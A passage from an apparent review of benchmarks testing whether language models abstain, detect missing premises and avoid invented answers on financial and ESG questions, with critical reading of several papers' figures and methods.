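|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, which now have successors. A developer judging only by accuracy would reject it, while one who set λ at 1 would adopt it for all four. The researchers also told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, and the models abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

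### Questions with no right answer

Some questions can't be answered from the available information. Any answer is a guess, so abstaining is right whatever the penalty. Tests also include answerable questions, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses AbstentionBench, a general test of this kind that combines 20 sets of questions. In the paper's sample, 3,678 of the 8,220 questions are unanswerable.

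AbstentionBench covers six reasons for abstaining, several of which also arise in finance. A question may leave out a necessary fact, or its answer may have changed since the model's training, as with the stock symbol PERF. It may have several meanings, as a question about "Scope 2 emissions" does. It may assume something false, for example by asking why revenue fell in a year when it rose. The other two reasons are that nobody can answer the question yet and that it is a matter of opinion.

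A model can abstain without refusing to answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether an answer counts as an abstention. The instructions tell that model to accept "Leopards don't have wings" as one, because the reply corrects the question's false premise. A marker who looked only for "I don't know" would count the same reply as a failure.

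### RealFin's missing premises

*RealFin*, from February 2026, applies the idea to finance. It has 2,020 multiple-choice questions in the style of professional exams for investment analysts (in English) and accountants (in Chinese). Of these, 1,178 are complete. The other 842 are revised versions in which two annotators with a background in finance removed a premise needed to reach a single answer, such as the outlook for interest rates, the method for valuing a company, a term in a loan contract or the accounting standard that applies.

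One revised question asks what an auditor should do after finding a serious misstatement caused by fraud, but omits which auditing standards apply. GPT-5.1-mini chose options B and C in the English version, with a confidence of 85 out of 100. In the Chinese version it chose all four options, with a confidence of 91. RealFin's answer key lists B and C, so the English answer counts as correct even though the model assumed a standard without stating it.

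Every revised question keeps a reference answer, and a model earns the mark by making the same assumption as the answer key. The prompt asked for letters only, so a model could not score by saying that something was missing. Accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't measure whether models decline to answer. To measure that, RealFin replaced the reference answer with "none of the above", which became the correct choice.

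The tests covered 15 models in three groups of five: general-purpose, finance and "reasoning-enhanced". Reasoning-enhanced models are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The last column averages the English and Chinese results.

| Group | Complete questions, English (%) | Revised questions, English (%) | "None of the above", group average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 74–81 | 86–90 | 52.5 |
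| Finance | 2–58 | 4–85 | 47.8 |
| Reasoning-enhanced | 70–84 | 73–89 | 77.8 |

General-purpose models were much better on complete questions. The two groups were close on "none of the above". But the best finance model there, Fin-R1-7B, averaged 81.1%, compared with 60.6% for the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The finance average is a poor guide to finance models in general, because two of the five scored far below the rest. FinGPT-7B, which was trained to classify news, often replied with labels such as "positive" and scored 3.5%. DISC-FinLLM-13B, built for conversations with customers, scored 16.1%. The other three averaged 73.1%. The average also depends on how the models are grouped. RealFin counts DianJin-R1-32B, a finance model, as reasoning-enhanced. Moving it to the finance group would raise that group's average to 53.7%, just above the general-purpose average.

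### Right choices, wrong reasons

A model can pick "none of the above" because it detects that a premise is missing or because the option looks safe. RealFin therefore also checks whether each model's explanation names the missing premise, and reports the results for eight models with downloadable weights. The table gives the English results for the six that could do the task.

| Model | Kind | Chose correctly (%) | Named the missing premise (%) | Average stated confidence (%) |
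|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | finance | 84.5 | 42.5 | 93.8 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | finance | 88.3 | 29.2 | 93.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | general-purpose | 89.1 | 20.7 | 95.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | general-purpose | 86.6 | 12.3 | 90.7 |
| CFGPT2-7B | finance | 75.2 | 8.5 | 82.6 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | finance | 84.7 | 8.4 | 92.9 |

XuanYuan3-70B and Fin-R1-7B chose correctly almost equally often, but Fin-R1-7B, which has a tenth of the parameters, named the missing premise five times as often. In Chinese, the gap between choosing correctly and naming the missing premise was wider for DianJin-R1-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but narrower for the other four models. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly in 84.6% of the Chinese cases and named the missing premise in 1.1%.

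These percentages may understate how often the models detected missing information, because the researchers asked each model to explain "why these options are correct", not to identify what was missing. RealFin also doesn't describe how the researchers graded the explanations.

Fin-R1-7B had a different weakness. It often identified the missing premise but then continued for another 200 to 300 tokens, working through situations the question hadn't mentioned. Rewarding models for reasoning more briefly might help, as suggested by the general finding in the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*.

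### Calibration and stated confidence

The scoring rule's threshold is useful only if a model can judge its own chance of being right. A model that does this well is *calibrated*. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Judged only by whether it chose correctly, XuanYuan3-70B looks slightly overconfident. Its average confidence was 92.9% and it chose correctly 84.7% of the time, a gap of 8 points. But for most of its correct choices, the explanation did not name the missing premise. If those choices are not counted as correct, the gap is 84.5 points. An analyst who reads "93% confident" would probably assume that the model had understood the problem.

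An average is also a weak test of calibration. In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always said "50%" would be right on average, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. RealFin doesn't show whether models were more often right when they stated higher confidence. Its averages do show that stated confidence is a poor way to choose between models, since all six in the table averaged between 83% and 96% while their success in naming the premise ranged from 8% to 43%. At λ = 4, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 80%, so a model following that rule would rarely abstain at these confidence levels.

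Fin-R1's certainty about the answers it invented in Hu and colleagues' test points the same way.

A number that a model writes in its answer is different from the probabilities it calculates internally. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that, after pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options matched how often those options were correct. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people or programs prefer. Later training can therefore damage a model's calibration. RealFin includes no base models, so it can't show whether financial training also damages calibration.

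### How far to trust RealFin's scores

Several of RealFin's results look wrong or need another explanation. The clearest example is that most models scored higher on English questions after the annotators removed a premise. Fin-R1-7B rose from 54.1% to 83.7%, and all five general-purpose models gained between 8 and 13 points. RealFin attributes this to the models' assumptions happening to match the answer key. That may be part of the reason, but the revised questions may also be easier.

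Some of the questions meant to be unanswerable seem to have an answer. One asks how the tax authorities treat a partnership with "pass-through" taxation. According to the answer key, they tax only the individual partners, which is what the term means. Another asks which extra fact is needed to calculate a tax, and it can be answered from the information given. If many of the questions are like this, "none of the above" is a weaker test than it appears. A model could work out the usual answer, fail to find it among the options and choose "none of the above" without identifying any missing information. That would also explain why so few explanations named what was missing.

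Scores on complete Chinese questions split by how the researchers accessed the models, not by whether the models specialised in finance. The seven models they ran on their own machines scored between 3% and 14%, while the seven they reached through the developers' online services scored between 69% and 81%. The low group includes GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model that scored 78.4% in English, and DianJin-R1-32B, which its developers trained on Chinese financial questions. RealFin attributes the low scores to a failure to understand the concepts, but a fault in how the researchers ran or marked the local models seems at least as likely.

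Neither the question format nor unreadable answers explain the split. Some of the Chinese questions have several correct options, and a model that misses one may get no credit, which would make scores below 25% more likely, but the online models faced the same kind of question. RealFin gives DianJin-R1-32B two scores on complete Chinese questions, 13.8% and 16.9%. These fit 42 correct answers out of 304 and 249 questions respectively, so the higher score may exclude 55 replies that the software couldn't read. Even that score is far below those of the online models.

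GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DianJin-R1-32B had the same scores on revised questions as on "none of the above" questions, to two decimal places and in both languages. RealFin suggests that they treated "none of the above" like any other wrong option, but that option was correct, so treating it as wrong would have given them low scores. More probably, the paper reports one set of results twice. If so, the reasoning-enhanced average would rest on only two models' results, those of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which averaged 71.2%, still well above the general-purpose average.

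The general-purpose models' scores also have problems. GPT-5.1-mini's overall score on complete Chinese questions is 80.8%, but its scores in the five subjects are 33%, 85%, 66%, 67% and 45%, which average about 59% when weighted by the number of questions RealFin lists for each subject. For four of the five general-purpose models, every subject score on revised Chinese questions is 1.10 times the score on complete ones. Separate tests wouldn't produce the same ratio 20 times, so one set of scores appears to have been calculated from the other.

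RealFin is therefore poor evidence for ranking finance models against general ones, especially in Chinese. Its contrast between XuanYuan3-70B and Fin-R1-7B is more credible, because the researchers ran both locally with the same prompt, and a 34-point difference in explanations across 367 questions is too large to be chance. RealFin attributes Fin-R1-7B's caution to reinforcement learning, but it didn't test Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Fin-R1-7B was made from, so it is unknown how much of that caution was there before the training. In Hu and colleagues' test, Fin-R1 invented answers more often than five general-purpose models.

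### Missing documents and badly worded questions

Real users also make mistakes, such as attaching the wrong file or misspelling a question. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) built a test called FailSafeQA around such mistakes. They work for Writer, which makes the finance model Palmyra-Fin, and they compared that model with 23 others.

The test has 220 examples based on American companies' annual reports, most of them more than 16,000 tokens long. Each example comes in seven versions. In five of them the model should answer:

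- the original question
- the question with spelling mistakes
- the question cut down to something like a search query
- the question in everyday words, such as "Why did the company make more money in 2017?"
- the original question with a badly scanned report, in which up to a tenth of the characters are wrong

In the other two versions, the report is missing or belongs to a different question, so the model should decline to answer. A general-purpose Qwen model graded every answer from 1 to 6, and a score of 4 or more was a pass.

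Kamble and colleagues calculate two scores from the grades. *Robustness* (R) is the share of examples in which a model passed all five answerable versions, so a single failure loses the example. *Context grounding* (G) is the share of correct refusals in the other two versions. They combine the scores into a measure they call compliance:

compliance = (1 + β²) × R × G / (β² × G + R)

A β below 1 gives more weight to refusing correctly, and they chose 0.5. The table gives all scores as percentages.

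| Model | Kind | Robustness | Declined, wrong report | Declined, no report | Context grounding | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin | finance | 83 | 95 | 66 | 80 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | general-purpose | 85 | 89 | 68 | 79 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | general-purpose | 83 | 81 | 66 | 74 | 76 |
| o3-mini | general-purpose | 90 | 67 | 51 | 59 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 85 | 52 | 43 | 47 | 52 |
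| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | general-purpose | 86 | 54 | 24 | 39 | 44 |

OpenAI's o3-mini coped best with bad wording and bad scans, but it made up an answer in 41% of the cases where it should have declined. Palmyra-Fin made up an answer in 20% of those cases, and it failed at least one answerable version in 17% of examples. An analyst who often uploads the wrong file would be safer with Palmyra-Fin, while one who works from poor scans might prefer o3-mini.

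Robustness and context grounding don't always trade off against each other. Qwen2.5-32B did well on both, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini did badly on both, with 58% for robustness and 44% for context grounding. Kamble and colleagues say the trade-off needs more research.

The clearest contrast in the table is between two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, neither specialised in finance. DeepSeek trained one of them on answers written by its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. That version was as robust as Qwen's own but correctly declined questions only half as often. The two versions had different later training, so this isn't a strict before-and-after test. Still, it suggests that training on worked answers, whatever their subject, can make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer, much as Li and Liu's financial fine-tuning did.

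The kind of request also affected how often models declined correctly. About a sixth of the examples ask for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, instead of an answer. o3-mini declined correctly in 63% of cases for ordinary questions but only 27% for writing requests, and Palmyra-Fin's rate fell from 83% to 65%. Kamble and colleagues suggest asking for the facts first, then the article.

Palmyra-Fin came first in a test run by Writer, the company that makes it, so the result deserves a close look. It led Qwen2.5-32B in context grounding by one point, but the test was small and its margin of error is about four points. Kamble and colleagues also introduced the compliance measure after seeing the results. If robustness and context grounding had equal weight (β = 1), both models would score about 82%, with Qwen2.5-32B very slightly ahead. The grader probably didn't favour Palmyra-Fin, since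 it was a Qwen model and any bias towards its own family would have helped Qwen2.5-32B.

In FailSafeQA, Palmyra-Fin declined questions it could not answer more reliably than most of the general-purpose models of early 2025, which are now old. The test doesn't include the same model without financial training, so it can't show that the training was responsible. Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, did about as well.

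### Asking for what is missing

A bank usually needs a model to do more than decline a question it can't answer. If a file doesn't show who ultimately owns a company, the person reviewing it has to request that information before judging the risk. In *FinRiskAtlas* (2026), Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work for the payments company Ant International, tested whether models request missing information when they should and whether they request the right information.

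The test uses 680 points from 104 completed reviews, which are in Chinese and have identifying details removed. At each point, the reviewer had either asked for more evidence or gone ahead, and the model saw only what the reviewer had known at the time. The reviewer had asked for more evidence at 583 of the points, so a program that always asked would match the reviewer 86% of the time without reading the file. The main measure therefore gives credit only if the model also requests evidence that the case lacked, as judged by experts who knew what turned up later.

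Zhong and colleagues found that, across 33 model set-ups, asking more often didn't reliably lead to better requests. General financial knowledge also poorly predicted performance on the individual tasks in a review, such as matching names or classifying risks. A bank that chose the model with the highest knowledge score could get one that scored up to 18 points below the best model on a particular task.

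## Sustainability questions: knowledge tests and checked answers

Two experts can read the same annual report and disagree about the answer to a sustainability question, whereas they should agree on the company's revenue. Such disagreement makes it harder to count a model's errors and to tell whether ESG training reduces them.

### Why ESG answers are hard to check

Companies write ESG reports under several sets of rules. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saad, Borrelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) covers a company's effects on the economy, society and the environment. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) has a separate standard for each industry and focuses on issues that matter financially to investors. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures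 (TCFD) covers the financial risks of climate change, and CDP sends out questionnaires on emissions, water and forests. The EU has the European Sustainability Reporting Standards. A question such as "What are this company's most important sustainability issues?" may therefore have different correct answers under GRI and SASB.

Figures can also be hard to find or read. One report gives emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and another in thousands of tonnes. Saad and colleagues describe a typical case in which a pie chart lacks a clear legend, the text mentions only "a significant drop", and the actual numbers are in a footnote.

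Loose wording can confuse even researchers. Saad and colleagues give "CO2 footprint reduced by 15%" and "Scope 1 emissions fell by 15%" as two ways of describing the same measure, but they may be different measures. Scope 1 covers only emissions from sources the company owns or controls, while a carbon footprint usually also includes emissions from purchased electricity and often from suppliers.

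Some companies exaggerate their environmental record, a practice known as greenwashing. If a model repeats an exaggerated claim from a company's report, its answer matches the report but may be factually wrong. Most ESG tests can't detect this error because they compare answers only with what the company wrote.

Outside ratings don't establish which answers are correct. Sun and colleagues point out that agencies such as MSCI and Sustainalytics often give the same company very different scores because they choose different indicators, weights and data. Jansen, in *Corporate Sustainability Analysis via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found similar disagreement over yes-or-no questions. Sustainability experts read the same documents as the Transition Pathway Initiative, an investor group that judges how companies manage their emissions, and disagreed with 16 of the 96 assessments they reviewed.

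### Knowledge of the standards

*ESGenius* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of ESG knowledge, has 1,136 multiple-choice questions about 231 documents. These include the GRI and SASB standards and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but no company reports. Each question has four possible answers and a "Not sure" option. The paper tested 50 models without source text, then retested the 43 with downloadable weights, giving them the passage that contains the answer. The table gives the percentage correct for some of the models.

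| Model | From memory | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.8 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.9 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 58.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.0 | 9.4 |

The passage helped 39 of the 43 models. With it, the small Qwen3-4B scored higher than o3, the best model, did from memory. This is a best case for retrieval, because the researchers supplied the right passage instead of having software search for it. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 9.4%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers, so the marking software probably couldn't read many of its replies.

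All 50 models were general-purpose, from the DeepSeek, Gemma, GPT, Llama and Qwen families, so the original ESGenius results can't show whether ESG training helps.

The scores also understate what models know about ESG. Qwen Max, a general-purpose model, wrote the questions, and the software then took up to 15 rounds to discard those that Qwen Max could answer. The remaining questions are unusually hard, at least for that model. An answer of "Not sure" also scores no higher than a wrong one, so the test rewards guessing.

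At least one reference answer in *ESGenius* looks wrong. Question 635 asks why few companies use energy service companies, which provide expertise in energy-saving projects and take on some of the financial risk. The reference answer is that financial institutions don't know enough about the benefits. But elsewhere, *ESGenius* says the IPCC report emphasises unequal information and conflicting incentives within firms, which is a different option. All 50 models were marked wrong on this question. *ESGenius* doesn't say how many of the other questions that no model was marked correct on have the same problem.

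*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026) makes the broader criticism that questions in existing ESG tests, including ESGenius, are largely detached from practical ESG work. Analysts rarely need to choose between four descriptions of a standard, but they can easily misread a company's figures if they don't know what the standard requires.

### An ESG-trained model on the same questions

Very few researchers have compared ESG-trained models with recent general-purpose ones. The most useful comparison from 2026 is *ESGPT* (Lee and Kim, 2026). Lee and Kim fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 30,000 examples, 90% of them about ESG, and called the result ESGPT. They tested it on six kinds of task, including the full set of ESGenius questions, answered from memory. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

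| Task | Qwen3-8B (base) | ESGPT | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a text concerns ESG | 73.3 | 84.3 | 82.6 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| Identify the ESG topic | 43.6 | 54.9 | 49.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Classify a company's commitments | 65.7 | 73.4 | 68.7 (GPT-4.1) |
| Classify the impact of an event | 59.1 | 65.9 | 71.1 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| Judge claims and evidence | 53.6 | 59.4 | 58.9 (Gemma 3 27B) |
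| Answer ESGenius questions | 60.2 | 63.8 | 72.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Average | 59.3 | 67.0 | 65.8 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |

ESGPT, a small model, has the highest average. But its training helped least with answering questions, where it scored only 3.6 points above its base model and 9 points below GPT-5.1. Llama-3.3-70B, an older general-purpose model, also outscored ESGPT on these questions, at 65.6%.

ESGPT's advantage is in sorting text, and some of it probably comes from learning how particular annotators apply their labels. In one example, a report describes safety training and competency checks for staff. The reference answer is that the passage contains an ESG commitment. ESGPT gave the same answer, but GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and two DeepSeek models did not. The general-purpose models' answer is reasonable, because the passage makes no explicit promise. ESGPT's training data included French and Japanese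 examples from some of the same datasets, translated into English, and it would have learned those annotators' standards from them. Lee and Kim found no duplicates between the training and test examples, so ESGPT didn't simply memorise the answers.

The gain on factual questions also depended on the base model. When Lee and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 30,000 examples, its average across the six tasks rose from 58.7% to 64.2%, but its score on the ESGenius questions fell from 62.5% to 61.2%. Training on all the available data lowered the ESGenius score much further, to 41.7% for the Qwen version and 33.0% for the Llama version. Lee and Kim attribute the larger drops to an imbalance in the full data, in which the tasks with the most examples crowd out the others.

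They also tested two versions of SusGen-GPT, an earlier specialised model fine-tuned on financial tasks and on writing sustainability reports. *ESGLens* (2026) describes it as approaching GPT-4 on such tasks. On the ESGenius questions, its Llama version scored 57.7% and its Mistral version 61.4%. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than both, and three general-purpose Mistral models of the same size scored between 59.0% and 60.0%.

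SusGen-GPT also made an error that would matter in a real report. Lee and Kim asked both ESG models 11 climate questions about the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, using its 2016 report. SusGen-GPT wrote that the company disclosed its Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, then added that the report gave no explicit Scope 3 data. Scope 3 covers emissions from a company's suppliers and from customers' use of its products. ESGPT gave the Scope 1 and 2 figures and noted that the report didn't explicitly mention Scope 3. ESGPT's developers selected this single report, so it is weak evidence of how often either model makes this error.

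GPT-5.1 now has successors, so ESGPT's gap to the best general-purpose model on factual questions may have widened.

### GPT-4o's answers, checked by people

Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o 270 questions about 94 reports that companies published between 2020 and 2024, and asked it for an answer, a page number and the format of the evidence (text, table or graphic). Two annotators, doctoral-level students in economics, sustainability or related subjects, checked each answer independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.69, 0.73 and 0.87 in the three groups of annotators.

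| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 126 | 46.7% |
| Incomplete | 94 | 34.8% |
| Hallucinated | 42 | 15.6% |
| Wrongly "not provided" | 8 | 3.0% |

GPT-4o gave a fully correct answer less than half of the time. Most of its failures were incomplete answers, which were more than twice as common as hallucinated ones. A hallucination detector would miss many of these incomplete answers.

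The same results can look much better or worse depending on what counts as an error. Counting answers that wrongly say "not provided" raises the hallucination rate to 18.5%. Sun and colleagues report that 84% of responses were correct, either initially or after annotators fixed them. This figure overstates GPT-4o's accuracy because it includes every incomplete answer and every wrong "not provided".

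These rates may be higher than an ordinary user would see. Sun and colleagues deliberately varied the wording of the questions to make hallucinations more likely, and GPT-4o is now an old model. They didn't test an ESG-trained model on the same questions, so the results are only a baseline for a general-purpose model.

They also asked GPT-4o whether each of its answers could be found in the report. Its judgements matched the annotators' in 80.4% of cases and its own original decision to answer or abstain in 83.7%. A company that used the same model to write and check answers would therefore miss some errors, because the model would often repeat its original mistake when checking.

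### Training models to say "not provided"

Sun and colleagues then tested whether training could reduce these errors in three small general-purpose models. They used 2,807 training examples, each with a passage from a report, a question and an answer checked by people. Where the passage didn't contain the answer, the correct response was "Not provided". The 300 test questions came from different reports, and 158 had no answer in the passage.

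They compared three kinds of training. Plain fine-tuning used only the question, passage and final answer. Two-step examples first stated whether the passage answered the question, then gave the answer. Four-step examples took the model through a longer routine:

1. Name the topic of the question.
2. Find and summarise the relevant parts of the report.
3. Decide whether they answer the question.
4. Give the answer or say "Not provided".

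| Model | Training | Answerable (% correct) | Unanswerable (% correct) | All questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 67.6 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| | plain | 81.0 | 99.4 | 90.7 |
| | two-step | 83.8 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| | four-step | 92.3 | 99.4 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 58.5 | 82.3 | 71.0 |
| | plain | 44.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| | two-step | 76.1 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| | four-step | 90.8 | 93.0 | 92.0 |
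| Mistral 7B | none | 77.5 | 83.5 | 80.7 |
| | plain | 61.3 | 96.8 | 80.0 |
| | two-step | 71.1 | 99.4 | 86.0 |
| | four-step | 81.0 | 98.1 | 90.0 |

Plain fine-tuning affected each model differently. It helped Llama with both kinds of question and made Gemma worse at both, though Gemma got only three fewer unanswerable questions right. Mistral became much better at unanswerable questions and much worse at answerable ones, probably because it had learned to say "Not provided" too readily. Its overall accuracy barely changed, so a tester looking only at that figure would have missed both effects.

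The four-step examples improved all three models on both kinds of question. Mistral's gain on answerable questions was only five out of 142, which could be chance, but the other gains were larger.

This seems to conflict with Li and Liu's experiment, in which a small amount of financial fine-tuning made a slightly earlier version of Mistral 7B far more likely to invent figures. The training examples probably explain the difference. None of Li and Liu's examples showed the model when to leave a number out, whereas many of Sun and colleagues' examples had "Not provided" as the right answer. The four-step ones also made the model look for evidence before it replied. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments used different tasks and measures.

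Little of the improvement seems to depend on ESG knowledge. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with HaluEval, a general test of hallucination, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, training new versions of the models on each. Four-step training gave every model its highest overall accuracy on both, which suggests that the models mainly learned how to check a text.

Plain fine-tuning cut Gemma's accuracy on HaluEval's unanswerable questions from 92.6% to 41.7%. With the four-step examples, accuracy returned to its original level.

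### Finding the page and reading the number

In Sun and colleagues' training experiment, the models received a passage with each question, but a user with a 200-page report needs software that finds the passage first. In *Climate Finance Bench*, Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) tested such software with 330 questions and 33 companies' reports. Seven analysts wrote the reference answers, and two ESG experts resolved unclear cases.

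The best system, which used the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 62% of the questions correctly. About 10% of its answers were incomplete, and the rest were wrong. Mankour and colleagues changed the search in stages to see which changes mattered.

| Search method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 54.8 |
| With keyword search added | 59.1 |
| With a second program to re-rank the results | 62.1 |
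| With reports converted to HTML | 57.3 |

Keyword search helps because it can match exact figures and units, which a search by meaning may miss. The HTML conversion was supposed to preserve the layout of tables, but it also added formatting tags that seem to have interfered with the search.

Mankour and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but their results only partly support this, because the choice of model also mattered. With the same search method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62%, DeepSeek-R1 60% and Qwen2.5-72B 44%. The 18-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is more than twice the improvement from better search.

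Questions that needed numbers were slightly easier than simple look-ups, with 69.7% answered correctly compared with 65.7%. In some cases the company had already done the calculation, so the system only had to find the result. Broad questions, such as which topics a company judged important, were harder because the evidence was scattered across the report.

The 62% may be too low because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which marked the answers, was stricter than human graders. On a sample of 330 answers, the human graders marked 52.7% as correct and Claude marked 41.8%. They agreed on only 69% of the answers. Claude also marked its own answers in the main test, but there is no sign that it was lenient overall.

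*ESGBench* (George and Saji, 2025) looked more closely at numbers. Its 119 questions cover 12 reports from ten companies. A simple retrieval system matched the reference answer exactly on only 21.0% of them. Of its numerical answers, 45.3% were within 2% of the reference and had matching units. The system found a page with the evidence for 70–80% of questions, so missing pages can't explain all of the errors. George and Saji blame mistakes with tables, with scale words such as "thousand", and with units such as tonnes and kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

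ESGBench has too few questions to compare subjects. The system scored 90.9% on strategy questions, but that seems to be 10 correct answers out of 11. George and Saji describe governance questions as comparatively easy, although the system scored 43.5% on them and 48.0% on environmental questions. Software generated all the questions and reference answers, and nobody has checked them by hand.

Saad and colleagues found a similar gap between using a source and answering correctly. They tested seven small general-purpose models on 100 machine-written questions about European companies' reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.61 and 0.82 for faithfulness to the retrieved passages but only between 0.39 and 0.45 for agreement with the reference answers. A language model assigned most of the scores.

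General-purpose models did even worse at predicting figures that companies report under the EU Taxonomy, the EU's classification of environmentally sustainable activities. *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) tested them on 190 company reports and found that they failed when given no worked examples. The paper concludes that reliable automation will need specialised, fine-tuned models, and Saad and colleagues also see room for fine-tuning on ESG material, but neither study tested a fine-tuned model.

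### Earlier ESG tools and models

Many early ESG tools were specialised systems built on general-purpose models, so their scores aren't evidence that ESG training helps. ChatReport, from 2023, searched a company's sustainability report and used a GPT model to answer questions based on the TCFD's recommendations. According to He, Zhou and colleagues, ChatClimate, from the same year, connected GPT-4 to a 3,000-page IPCC report to make its answers about climate change more accurate. Another system used GPT-4 to extract ESG data from Hong Kong-listed companies' reports, with 76.9% accuracy according to *ESGLens*.

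ChatReport's developers reported that 83% of its answers were free of hallucinations and that its accuracy was 75%. Jansen objects that these figures are hard to verify, because an expert has to check each answer by hand, and that the developers didn't compare ChatReport with a simpler system. Jansen built CorSus to make such checks easier. It contains 2,400 yes-or-no answers from the Transition Pathway Initiative about 100 companies' climate management. The systems tested had to reach the same answers from the companies' own documents.

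ChatReport's method, running on GPT-3.5, matched 61.7% of the reference answers, compared with 58.9% for the same search and model with a plain prompt. Better search raised the score to 64.3%, and switching to a newer search model and GPT-4o raised it to 69.3%. The reference answer was "yes" in about 59% of cases, so a program that always said "yes" would have scored less than three points below ChatReport's method. The retest doesn't disprove the original 75%, which came from different questions and a different way of marking.

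ChatReport's prompt made GPT-3.5 more careful. When Jansen supplied passages that were from the right company but irrelevant to the question, GPT-3.5 still answered "yes" in 63 of 96 cases with the plain prompt. With ChatReport's prompt, which tells the model to respond as a senior analyst with expertise in climate science, the number fell to 32.

CorSus also provides a rare comparison of climate and finance models with a general-purpose base. ClimateGPT is a language model that was further trained on climate material. Jansen tested its 7-billion-parameter version and a finance model of the same size against Llama 2 7B chat, which Jansen lists as the base of both. All three models received only relevant passages, so search errors could not affect the results. The table shows the percentage of answers with a correct explanation.

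| Model | Kind | Plain prompt | ChatReport's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | general-purpose, base | 53.1 | 65.6 |
| Adapt-finance 7B | finance | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| ClimateGPT 7B | climate | 29.9 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | general-purpose, newer | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 66.7 | 77.1 |

Both specialised models explained their answers correctly less often than the base model. But the base model answered "yes" to all 96 questions, which is a serious fault. The specialised models sometimes answered "no", but those answers were wrong more often than right. ClimateGPT's results with the plain prompt cover only 77 of the 96 questions, perhaps because some of its replies contained no clear yes or no. The test is small and the models are old, but it provides no evidence that climate or finance training made these models more reliable.

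Specialised search models also had mixed results. One that its developers had tuned on climate claims from Wikipedia was worse at finding relevant passages than its base model. Jansen's version, tuned on the CorSus documents, did better than its base model but worse than the best general-purpose search models of the time.

*Efficacy of Large Language Models for Systematic Reviews* (Shah, Mehendale and Kanthi, 2024) reports the clearest early success for ESG fine-tuning. Models had to classify 88 academic papers by whether each had found a positive, negative or mixed relationship between ESG and financial performance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on 238 papers that people had already classified raised its accuracy from 59.1% to 77.3%, or 16 more papers classified correctly. The full-size GPT-4o scored between 48.9% and 67.0%, depending on the prompt, and Llama 3 8B between 62.5% and 68.2%.

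NYU Stern's *AI Support for Interpreting ESG Investing Performance* reports a 28% improvement over the base models. This is a relative figure, and the average gain over GPT-4o and Llama 3 was about 17 percentage points. The comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3 is uneven because GPT-4o received the full papers and Llama 3 received only the abstracts.

The study shows how a model can misread ESG evidence, but it doesn't measure invented facts, because the fine-tuned model was sorting papers into three groups. One paper found that companies with higher carbon emissions had higher share returns. GPT-4o classed this as a positive relationship, but higher emissions mean a worse ESG record, so the relationship between ESG performance and returns was negative. GPT-4o made nine mistakes of this kind. Its stated confidence didn't help identify mistakes, averaging 94% when it classified papers correctly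 on this question and 92% when it didn't.

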